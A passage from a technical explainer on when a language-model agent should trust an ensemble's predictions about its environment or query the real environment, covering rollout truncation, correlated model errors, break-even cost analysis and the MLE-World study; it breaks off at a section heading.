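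Both thresholds come from the model's uncertainty about steps recorded in the real environment. The single-step threshold is the 99th percentile of this uncertainty, and the accumulated threshold is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 99th percentile is 0.5 bits and the 1st is 0.01 bits, a rollout stops when a single step exceeds 0.5 bits or the total exceeds 1 bit. It can then last 100 steps at 0.01 bits each, but only 10 steps at 0.1 bits. Infoprop applies separate thresholds to each number in the state and stops when any of them is exceeded. A language model that fills in a form could use separate thresholds for each field.

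Infoprop's rollouts were longer on average than those of MBPO and the 2024 method in all but one of the main tasks, and the imagined data stayed closer to the real data. The policies learned at least as well as with the 2024 method and much better than with MBPO. The stopping rule isn't the only cause of these gains, because Infoprop also corrects each imagined state for the members' disagreement. Learning on a simulated humanoid was unstable, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute mainly to the way the policy learned from the data. The method also relies on the members being right on average, so an error they all share adds nothing to the running total.

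Stopping rollouts early can also save computation while the predictor is still learning. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a model of a four-legged robot, using five heads on a shared network. Each training rollout ran for at least four steps, then ended when the heads' disagreement passed a threshold or the rollout reached 32 steps.

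| Training rollouts | Rollout steps used | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 steps after a warm-up | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Stopped on disagreement after a warm-up | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The disagreement rule used 72% fewer steps than the 32-step rule, but a fixed length of 8 used 66% fewer without measuring disagreement. The disagreement rule's advantage was its accuracy over long rollouts.

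### Giving uncertain steps less weight

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) keeps uncertain steps but reduces their influence on learning by weighting each one by 1/(1 + σ). Seven ensemble members each make several random predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of all of them, so it includes chance variation as well as disagreement between members.

When Aghabozorgi and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in a task where a simulated humanoid had to run, the policy learned more slowly and, early in training, could do worse than a policy that used no model. With the weights, performance improved as they lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 4 to 6 steps, and 8 steps did little or no harm. This is good evidence that σ was useful, although 8 steps is still short. They also chose the rollout length for each task by experiment, so WIMLE combines weighting with a fixed length.

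The mathematical argument for weighting assumes that the errors in different steps are independent and average to zero. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a rollout, where one error leads to the next. The experiment therefore supports the method better than the mathematical argument does.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement among small predictors to filter out unreliable imagined rollouts before the policy learns from them. They also reward the agent for exploring unfamiliar parts of the actual environment, where disagreement is high, so that it can learn what happens there. The combined method outperformed earlier ones in simulated driving, robot control, Atari games and mazes.

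### When disagreement stops tracking the error

All the rules based on σ assume that disagreement rises as a rollout goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption can fail in a widely used kind of world model, which compresses camera images into an internal summary and predicts the next summary. When they started rollouts from unfamiliar states, the predictions tended to drift towards familiar ones, where the ensemble members agreed even though the real robot would have been somewhere else. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model predicted too much reward. In contrast, a model that predicted the robot's measured positions became unstable and showed high disagreement as its errors grew. A language-model ensemble might similarly drift from an unusual kitchen to a typical one on which all its members agree.

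*Nothing to Disagree About* tested another image-based model, of a robot pushing a block, and did not find this drift. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with the error (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship) fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. With all steps pooled, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. In such a case, checking the environment after a fixed number of steps would work as well as using a threshold on σ, and it needs no ensemble.

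### What may not carry over to language models

None of these predictors is a language model. In most of the control tasks, the robot's sensors report its full state, whereas the household agent cannot see inside cupboards. Errors in joint angles usually start small and grow, so there is time for disagreement between ensemble members to grow too. A text prediction can go from right to completely wrong in one step, for example by placing the apple in the wrong room.

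The ensembles also differ. The control networks learn from the environment in which they are used, and designers can set thresholds from thousands of recorded steps. Language-model members usually share most of their training, which may not have included the environment. They also need far more computation. With five members, a ten-step rollout takes 50 language-model calls, and comparing ten such plans takes 500.

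Weighting rollouts by their uncertainty suits training better than acting. When a policy is trained on thousands of rollouts, the doubtful ones can be given less influence, but the household agent either puts the apple in the microwave or does not. The agent could still use weights to compare plans, by discounting the number of steps a doubtful plan is expected to save.

### Language models that simulate whole tasks

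In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested whether plans made inside a language model work in the real environment. Seven agents carried out complete tasks inside a trained predictor, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed plans by the success rate of agents that had acted in the real environment from the start. These are the averages for a predictor based on Qwen2.5-7B:

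| Environment | One-step accuracy | Success, acting in reality | Success, replayed plans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

If the errors in WebShop were independent and each one ruined the plan, fewer than 10% of ten-step plans would still work. The ratio of 0.67 suggests that many errors did no damage, perhaps because they were about products the agent ignored. The high ratios in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are probably higher than an agent would achieve in practice, because the predictor started with a full description of the surroundings.

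Li and colleagues attribute the drift in WebShop mainly to search results, which are too varied to predict. When they started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for the agent based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so a single query at the search step prevented most of the drift. This favours querying the environment at the least predictable step rather than at regular intervals, although the result is for a single agent.

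Rollouts were also less reliable when the agent behaved differently from the one that produced the training data. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent, the ratio was 0.70 in ScienceWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. In a separate ScienceWorld test with less training data, GPT-4o mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the data came from several agents instead of one.

A much shorter prediction was useful even in WebShop. Before buying anything, which ends the task, the agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the predictor forecast success. This check did not measure the predictor's uncertainty. With up to two simulations per task, all seven agents' success rates rose, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. Allowing more simulations did not reliably help. The agent based on GPT-5 gained 2.3 points with a limit of two and 0.5 points with a limit of 50.

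### When other people also act

Rollouts are harder when the environment contains other people. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the game carries them out together. The models predicted the next board, either from the true current board or from their own previous prediction. The score, F1, measures how well the predicted armies and fleets match the real ones, with 100 for a perfect match. At the fifth step, the scores were:

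| Model | Orders given to the model | From the true board | From its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the game | All players' | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, not trained on it | All players' | 96.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the game | One player's | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, not trained on it | One player's | 86.6 | 53.9 |

Training greatly reduced the build-up of errors when the model knew every player's orders. A real player knows only their own, and with only that information both models lost more than 30 points by predicting from their earlier predictions. Ensemble disagreement may not help much here, because well-trained members could agree on the odds of each opposing move, as they did about the ten cupboards.

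An agent can sometimes avoid a chain of predictions by predicting the end result directly. Ni and colleagues also had models predict whether prices on Polymarket, a betting market, would fall, stay the same or rise over 24 hours. Given only one trader's orders, the trained Qwen3-8B was right 59.0% of the time with a direct forecast and 57.0% with a chain of hourly ones, even though the chain used the real trading activity for each hour. The two GPT-6 models, which had no such training, did better with the chain. For the household agent, a direct forecast would predict whether the apple will be cold and in the microwave after all ten actions. Each member would make one prediction, giving one μ and one σ for the whole plan, which the designer could calibrate like any other prediction.

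Choosing between rollouts also favors plans that look good because of prediction errors. Suppose none of ten plans works, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly looking successful. The agent then has a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, and it will choose such a plan. In the Diplomacy tests, an agent chose the set of orders that the predictor rated best out of up to ten. When the predictor knew only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates but the real gain did not. Complete plans made inside the trained models also succeeded far less often in the real game than plans made in the real game. A gate should therefore be stricter about a plan the agent picked from many than about one it would have followed anyway.

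Neither Li and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues used an ensemble to stop or weight rollouts, and no published study appears to have done so with language models. Until someone tests this, a fixed rollout length is the safer choice. The designer can set it by replaying recorded tasks, feeding the predictor its own predictions, and finding the step at which the share of rollouts that have gone wrong passes c/L.

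## When every member is confidently wrong

Suppose the household agent cools an apple in the fridge, leaves it on the counter and spends the next 30 steps on another job. When it needs the apple, it queries the ensemble for the probability that the apple is cold. Every member's input includes the agent's record of taking the apple out of the fridge, and the five probabilities range from 0.94 to 0.98. Their mean μ is 0.96 and their standard deviation σ is 0.014, so the gate accepts the guess "cold" without checking. But the apple has warmed up, and the agent loses 10 steps.

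Neither of the gate's tests can detect this mistake, because μ is far from 0.5 and σ is close to zero. Calibration helps only a little. If predictions of 0.96 are wrong 15% of the time in recorded tasks, calibration lowers them all to 0.85, whether right or wrong, and the agent still guesses. Such errors may be common. In the EnvProbe experiment, the agent held 94% of its wrong beliefs with high confidence, though the experiment measured one model's stated confidence.

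### How members come to share a mistake

Most language models are trained on much the same text. If apples are usually in a fruit bowl in that text, models from every developer will predict that the apple is there. Adapters have even more in common, because each is a small change to the same base model. A mistake in the base model appears in all five members unless the adapters' training happens to correct it.

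An error in the prompt can also make every member wrong at once. If the agent's notes wrongly describe the microwave as empty, rewording the question five times leaves the false note in all five prompts. An outdated observation has the same effect, as with the warm apple. Using members from different developers may avoid some of the mistakes that come from training, but it doesn't correct errors in the record they all receive.

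### Why more members do not help

Let s² be the variance of one member's error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two members. Each error then consists of a part that all members share, with variance ρs², and a part of the member's own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging K members shrinks only their own parts:

variance of the average error = s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes this limit as classical ensemble theory. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of one member's variance. The middle column uses the average correlation that Kohli (2026) measured among nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

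| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| 9 | 11% | 46% | 64% |
| 20 | 5% | 42% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 39% | 60% |

With a ρ of 0.6, five members remove 32% of the variance and an unlimited number would remove only 40%.

The shared part of the error also cancels out when the program compares the members. On average, σ² (calculated with K − 1) equals (1 − ρ)s², so with a ρ of 0.6 it reflects only 40% of the variance in a member's error. Averaging the members' predictions already reduces that 40%. Adding members makes σ a more precise estimate of their individual errors, but σ still doesn't measure the error they share.

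### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kohli converts the correlation ρ between K models into an equivalent number of independent votes, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). The nine models, from seven families, were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and groups of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above about 2.6.

The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people chose. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. With a 9.1% error rate, the household agent should still guess rather than check, because a guess would waste 0.91 steps on average. But if a mistake wasted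 more than 22 steps, the agent should check even when all members agree.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and were split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. Disagreement can therefore reveal a mistake even when no model is right, as long as the question has more than one wrong answer. A yes/no question has only one, which is another reason to ask for the apple's location as a single question with ten options.

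In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a designer who picked them for diversity would have had almost no warning that they shared errors.

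Complete agreement on a wrong answer is much rarer in a large group. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. They all chose the same wrong answer to just one of these, and 36 of them shared a wrong answer on six more.

The average correlation between pairs of members' errors doesn't determine how often all members of an ensemble are wrong together. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. They are never all wrong if the number of wrong members is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always odd. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all the models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations of all the pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate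 could be from 3% to 8%, but the designer should still count unanimous errors directly instead of estimating them from pairs.

### Disagreement in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement can shrink as predictors get larger. If each member of an ensemble is an average of many networks, the networks' individual errors cancel out within each average, so the members become nearly identical and the disagreement between them disappears. Kirsch suggests that one very wide network may behave like such an average.

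Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their accuracy stayed about the same but their mutual information fell, on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothes. Kirsch also extracted ten differing sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Less disagreement does not always mean worse ranking. In the digit experiment, mutual information became slightly better at separating clothes from digits as the networks grew. In a test with larger image classifiers, combining them into bigger averages made disagreement somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The safest conclusion is that the designer must set the gate's threshold τ again whenever they change to a larger model, because the old value may trigger too few queries.

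None of these networks was a language model. In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement captured a larger share of the missing knowledge as the models grew. Both findings could be true, because larger models also have less missing knowledge.

### Agreement in a changed world

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, from September 2026, tested uncertainty scores after a change in the environment. Its predictors work with images and simulated robots, not text. The researchers trained them in a maze with one room sealed, then opened the door and followed fixed routes through it. A useful score should be higher in the newly opened room than in the familiar ones.

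Disagreement among three independently trained copies of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, had an AUROC of 0.21, so it was usually lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. The ensemble raised no alarms in ten walks through the door. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so the copies made sharp predictions about it even though they had not been trained on it.

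Some existing scores did work with other world models. With EMERALD, for example, disagreement among five small heads had an AUROC of 0.83. In a second test, the researchers replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. Most scores for DreamerV3 changed by less than 15%, some in the wrong direction. With another world model, however, the heads' disagreement rose fourfold on a walking task.

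Disagreement can also fall during a rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues studied *latent dynamics models*, which work with compressed camera images, and found that imagined states drifted from unfamiliar to familiar ones. As they drifted, the disagreement among five one-step predictors fell. Some fall was expected, because the researchers had picked the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement. But the error in the robot's predicted position grew as the disagreement fell.

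These are not language models either, but if a language-model ensemble behaved the same way, a gate could compare τ with the highest σ since the last real observation, not just the latest. Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would solve the problem, because they suspect the drift comes from how the world model compresses images. In their tests, real observations did reduce errors from unfamiliar starting states.

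### Errors that a second model can catch

Many errors are not shared between language models, and a second model often detects them better than the first model's own confidence does. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* scores one model's answer by how improbable it is under a second model. On MMLU exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's predictions. It was better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. The check takes one pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate any text.

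On TriviaQA, the first model's own confidence was sometimes a better signal than a second model's check. When Qwen-7B checked a small Llama model, the AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the Llama model's own entropy.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compared two answers from each of five models from different developers with ten answers from one model. Using five models was better for ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This difference was smaller where the model was already unsure, so cross-model disagreement adds most where one model is confident. It was most informative for questions with a single right answer, such as whether an apple is cold.

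The size of the benefit follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two members have error rates p₁ and p₂ on yes/no facts, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each of the two members is wrong on 10% of facts and ρ is 0.36. Both are then wrong on 4.2% of facts, so the second member exposes 58% of the first one's errors. Over 100 facts, the household agent would find 11.5 disagreements and use 23 steps to check them. The 4.2 shared errors would waste another 42 steps, for a total of 65, compared with 100 for an agent that trusted one member and 200 for one that checked everything. The ensemble is worth having in this example, even though it misses two fifths of the first member's errors.

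### Members from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to combine models from different families. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and trained small classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

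A new member's accuracy often matters more than its model family. In the example with 10% error rates, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the new member is wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, the probability is 4.3%, which cancels the benefit. Individual pairs in the study had shared-error rates from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would do better to test the actual pairs than to choose by family. The added models may also differ in price and speed.

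Asking the opposite question can expose some shared errors without any known answers. If two members accept both "the apple is cold" and "the apple is not cold", they must share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues looked for such contradictions in cases where the text answers of two models both accepted a false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found them in 30% to 78% of these cases, depending on the dataset and models. Asking both questions doubles the number of calls, and it would not have helped with the warm apple, because members that trust an old record will consistently reject "not cold".

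### Learning from past errors

A program can also learn to recognize shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on claims that two language models had both accepted, each labelled true or false. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the same datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets. The detector needs labelled mistakes for training and access to the models' internal activity, which most commercial models don't provide.

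The Lucid World Model, the design proposed in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, learns how much experience supports each prediction:

doubt = W / (W + S)

S is the amount of evidence the model assigns to a state-action pair, and W is a constant. If W is 2, doubt is 1 with no evidence and 0.2 with 8 units of evidence. Training lowers S wherever recorded experience doesn't support it, so a sharp prediction can still have high doubt. In the maze test, the doubt score had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.96 on all four world models, and it raised an alarm on 8 of the 10 walks where the ensemble raised none.

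The researchers also let an agent turn back when uncertainty stayed high in a dead end with repainted walls. In a single pair of runs, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps with this rule and 362 without it. The score needs no extra computation when the agent acts, but the developer has to train the world model for it. No published study appears to have tried it with a language model.

For a household agent, a simpler version would be a table of past errors. If 8 of the last 20 predictions about food left on the counter were wrong, the agent should check the next one whatever σ is, because the 40% error rate is above its limit of 20%. The table needs true answers for predictions the agent would normally trust, which random audits can supply.

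### Checks that ignore σ

A rule based on a fact's age works even when every member reads the same outdated record. Suppose a fact has a probability h of changing at each step. If a check takes c steps and a mistake wastes L, the agent should check again after t steps when

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ > c / L

With an h of 2%, the household agent should check after 12 steps. If a mistake wasted 50 steps, it should check after 3. In the opening example the agent had been away for 30 steps, and the chance of a change by then would be 45%. The designer has to estimate h from recorded tasks, separately for each kind of fact, since a cooled apple warms up much sooner than a cupboard gets moved. No published study appears to have tested an age limit on its own, and in EnvProbe's score, age affected the accuracy of the agent's beliefs much less than importance did.

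This rule accounts for importance through L, which matters most when an action is irreversible. Oh and colleagues warn of agents that make expensive bookings, change databases or issue irreversible commands. They suggest that a booking agent should resolve its uncertainty before finalising a reservation, but they don't test a rule that requires such checks.

If unanimous predictions are wrong 1% of the time and a check takes 2 steps, a mandatory check is worthwhile when recovering from a mistake would take more than 200 steps. Recovering from the deletion of a file's only copy could easily take that many. Qu's planner requires observed facts for every plan it commits to, whereas the mandatory check applies only before irreversible actions. If a task depends on ten guesses and only one of them precedes such an action, the mandatory check adds 2 steps instead of 20.

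Someone must first list the irreversible actions and the facts each one depends on. If a language model writes the list, the model may leave out an action for the same reason every ensemble member misjudges it. The agent should also check the facts just before it acts, because an observation from 30 steps earlier may be out of date.

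## Testing whether the gate is worth having

A gate needs extra model calls, thresholds and calibration data, none of which a household agent would need if it checked every fact. To find out whether the gate is worth having, the designer has to compare it with simpler strategies on the same tasks and count everything each strategy uses, including the ensemble's computation.

### What to compare the gate with

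A useful test includes these alternatives:

- *Always querying* gives the success rate of an agent that never relies on a guess.
- *Never querying* reveals how much harm the guesses do without a gate.
- *Random querying*, at the same rate as the gate, separates the benefit of choosing the right facts from the benefit of making that many queries.
- *One model's confidence* is the cheaper signal that an ensemble has to beat.
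- *The agent's own choice* leaves the decision to the language model, with no explicit rule.
- *An oracle* queries only the predictions that are wrong. It is possible only in a test, where the true answers are known, and it sets a limit on what a better choice of queries could gain.

Song and Cai's tests of EnvProbe included an oracle that knew which beliefs were wrong. In one comparison, the oracle ended with 36.4% of its beliefs correct, only 2.3 percentage points more than a version of EnvProbe in which a second model call reviewed each choice (34.1%). When the gap is this small, a better uncertainty score can't help much, so the designer has more reason to look at the number of checks or how the agent uses the answers.

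The test itself has four steps:

1. Run the agent with the gate switched off, and record every member's predictions with the true answers.
2. Use some of the tasks to set the thresholds for all the strategies, then leave the thresholds alone.
3. Replay the predictions from the remaining tasks through each strategy, so that all of them face the same facts.
4. Run each strategy live on the remaining tasks, with the same starting conditions and step limit, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.

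The strategies differ only in which facts they query, so the replay gives precise error rates. The live runs are still necessary because a wrong guess or an opened cupboard changes what the agent encounters next.

### What to measure

The main results are task success, the number of queries and the resources they use, and the error rate among guesses. Each can mislead on its own, since an agent can avoid wrong guesses by checking everything or avoid queries by always guessing. Qu reports success rates for Active Epistemic Control without query counts, so those results can't show whether its gate saved any queries.

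Small improvements in task success are also hard to detect. A designer needs about 435 separate tasks for each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level, but ALFWorld's standard test has only 134. Error rates among guesses are easier to measure because one task can contain many predictions.

Each threshold gives one error rate at one query rate. The designer can vary the threshold to plot error rate against query rate, then compare strategies at any query rate. For the 400 invented predictions used earlier to choose τ, the error rate among guesses falls from 15.8% with no queries to 9% when the agent queries a quarter of the facts and 6% when it queries half. With random querying, the error rate stays at about 15.8% however many facts the agent queries. The oracle reduces it to zero by querying 15.8% of the facts.

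*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives real examples of points on such a curve. Agents attempted 200 tasks three times each, and the researchers accepted an answer only if all three runs agreed. Agents based on Llama, Claude and GPT-5 had accepted answers on 54% to 62% of the tasks, and 87% to 88% of those answers were right, which is 6 to 14 points higher than with a single run. If the agents had queried the environment on the remaining tasks, the query rate would have been 38% to 46%, and 12% to 13% of their guesses would have been wrong. But the method takes three times the computation, and for 61% of Claude's errors, all its runs made the same mistake. Each agent's runs also come from one model, so they don't show what a true ensemble would achieve.

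The table compares the alternatives on the 400 invented predictions. A check takes 2 steps, a mistake wastes 10, and each model call takes as long as 0.05 steps. For simplicity, we assume a single model is as accurate as the ensemble's mean prediction. The count of 40 mistakes for one model's confidence is also invented.

| Strategy | Checks | Wrong guesses | Steps for checks and mistakes | Steps for model calls | Total |
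|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 400 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Never check | 0 | 63 | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Check a quarter at random | 100 | 47 | 670 | 20 | 690 |
| One model's confidence | 100 | 40 | 600 | 20 | 620 |
| Five-member gate, τ = 0.15 | 100 | 27 | 470 | 100 | 570 |
| Oracle | 63 | 0 | 126 | 20 | 146 |

Random checking is worse than no checking here because fewer than 20% of predictions are wrong, which is too few to justify checking them at random. The ensemble's four extra calls per fact take 80 steps in total. To make up for those steps, the ensemble has to prevent more than 8 mistakes that the single-model gate would let through, and in this example it prevents 13.

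### The break-even condition

Let g be the fraction of facts that the agent guesses, r the error rate among those guesses, and k the cost of running the ensemble for one fact. A check costs c and a mistake costs L, as before. An agent that always checks pays c per fact. With the gate, it pays on average

k + (1 − g) × c + g × r × L

The gate costs less than always checking if this is below c, which simplifies to

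g × (c − rL) > k

Each guess saves a check but has an expected loss of rL. The gate is worth having if the average saving over all facts, including those the agent still checks, is larger than the resources the ensemble uses. All the quantities must be in the same unit, such as seconds or dollars.

The gate must also beat an agent that never checks. If q is the error rate among the predictions that the gate sends for checking, and k₁ is the cost of one model call, the condition is

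(1 − g) × (qL − c) > k − k₁

The gate is worth having if the benefit of preventing mistakes outweighs the burden of the checks and the extra model calls. This comparison assumes that the agent would make the same guesses without a gate.

The gate would meet both conditions if the household agent were a real robot whose steps take 20 seconds each and whose model calls take 1 second each. Five calls would then take as long as 0.25 steps. With a τ of 0.15, the robot guesses 75% of the facts and is wrong about 9% of those. This saves 0.75 × (2 − 0.9), or 0.825 steps per fact, well above the 0.25 steps for the calls. With 27 errors in 300 guesses, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, but the saving would still be 0.525 steps. The gate also beats never checking. Of the 100 predictions it sends for checking, 36 are wrong, so the left side of the second condition is 0.25 × (3.6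 − 2), or 0.4 steps, which is more than the 0.2 steps for the four extra calls.

The gate can fail when the agent plays the same task as a text game. The game responds almost instantly, so nearly all the time in a step goes to the model call that chooses the action. If a prediction takes as long as choosing an action, the ensemble takes as long as 5 steps per fact, while a check takes only 2. Even with an ensemble that was never wrong, the agent would be slower than one that always checked. A test that counts only game steps would miss this because it leaves out the time spent on predictions. If short yes/no predictions took a twentieth as long as choosing an action, k would fall from 5 to 0.25, the same as for the robot, and the gate would meet both conditions.

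A gate can also fail when mistakes waste many steps. If each mistake wasted 30 steps, the robot would lose an average of 2.7 steps per guess at a τ of 0.15, which is more than a check takes. Lowering τ to 0.05 would reduce the error rate to 6% and the fraction guessed to 50%. This would save only 0.1 steps per fact, less than the 0.25 steps the ensemble takes. A single-model gate with the same error rate would narrowly pass, because its one call takes 0.05 steps.

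### MLE-World

*MLE-World* (October 2026) reports the most complete test of a gate for a language-model world predictor, but its gate uses one model's token probability rather than an ensemble.

The agent writes programs for machine-learning competitions, runs them, and uses the output to repair or improve them. A query is a run, which requires training and evaluating a machine-learning model. To avoid some of these runs, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on records of 497,056 earlier runs. The predictor receives the program, a list of the installed software, a summary of the data, and the time limit. It predicts the type of any error, the text the program will print, and its score on data held back from training.

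The predictor gives the type of error first, as a single token chosen from 82 options, one of which means "no error". The gate uses the probability of the most likely option as its confidence in the whole prediction. This needs no extra model calls, because the agent has already made the prediction to compare programs.

The predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 programs left out of training, compared with 41.1% for the better of two larger models without this training. Another language model judged the matches, agreeing with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases. For successful runs, it counted a predicted score as a match if it was within 15% of the real one. The predictor was correct for 86.8% of programs that ran cleanly and 76.0% of those that crashed, but only 46.1% of those that ran out of time or were interrupted.

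These were new programs for 17 competitions that the predictor had already seen in training. On three unfamiliar competitions, its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the better of the larger models. The tests of the gate used only the familiar competitions.

#### Separate thresholds for success and failure

The agent runs a program if confidence in the predicted output is below a threshold, and otherwise treats that output as real. The threshold depends on the predicted outcome, because a program expected to succeed typically takes 115 seconds to run, and one expected to fail takes 3 seconds. A 3-second check is worth running even when the prediction is much less likely to be wrong, and it also returns the exact error message the agent needs to repair the program.

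The researchers picked two candidate thresholds for each outcome, using the 1,700 programs:

| Predicted outcome | Confidence threshold | Wrong predictions among skipped runs | Running time skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

They then tried three combinations on the same 17 competitions, in three-hour runs with one random seed, and kept the best one for each search method. All five methods used 0.50 for predicted successes. For predicted failures, three used 0.56 and two used 0.83, although an appendix gives 0.56 for the final run of one of those two.

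One seed is a weak basis for this choice. With the same success threshold, one method's average score was 20.9 at a failure threshold of 0.83 and 47.2 at 0.56. Much of that difference is probably due to chance.

A success threshold of 0.50 hardly acts as a gate, since it skips 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes. Two fixed rules instead determine much of what the agent runs. The agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, whatever the confidence, because it can submit only a program whose score it has verified. It never runs a program that the predictor expects to run out of time.

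#### Time saved and quality

The researchers tested the gate with five ways of using predictions to search for better programs. At each step the agent considers four candidates. It can revise them one after another (Sequential), compare them in pairs (Pairwise), combine them into a new program (Fusion) or choose the best predicted score (Best-of-N). The fifth method, UCB, also gives a bonus to candidates with uncertain predictions. Each result averages 51 runs of 12 hours, three for each competition, and the score is the average percentage of human entries that the agent's program beat:

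| Search method | Score without gate | Score with gate | Change ± standard error | Running time without gate (hours) | Running time with gate (hours) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 51.3 | 55.4 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 | 31.5% |
| Pairwise | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 7.84 | 5.14 | 34.5% |
| Fusion | 47.5 | 52.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 7.93 | 4.77 | 39.8% |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 | 52.9 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 8.87 | 5.98 | 32.6% |
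| UCB | 52.1 | 51.1 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 8.90 | 6.22 | 30.0% |

An agent without any predictor scored 45.4 and spent 9.94 hours running programs.

The savings of 30% to 40% are large compared with their standard errors, which are about half an hour or less. The effect on quality is much less certain. For Sequential, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 17. Fusion's gain looks clear, but in earlier eight-hour runs Fusion scored slightly lower with the gate (46.4) than without it (47.2). The gate broadly maintained quality, but these results can't establish an improvement.

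Every run had the same 12-hour limit, so the agent used the time saved to consider more programs rather than to finish sooner. In the eight-hour runs, Best-of-N added an average of 115.5 programs to its search with the gate and 68.3 without it.

#### The comparison with random skipping

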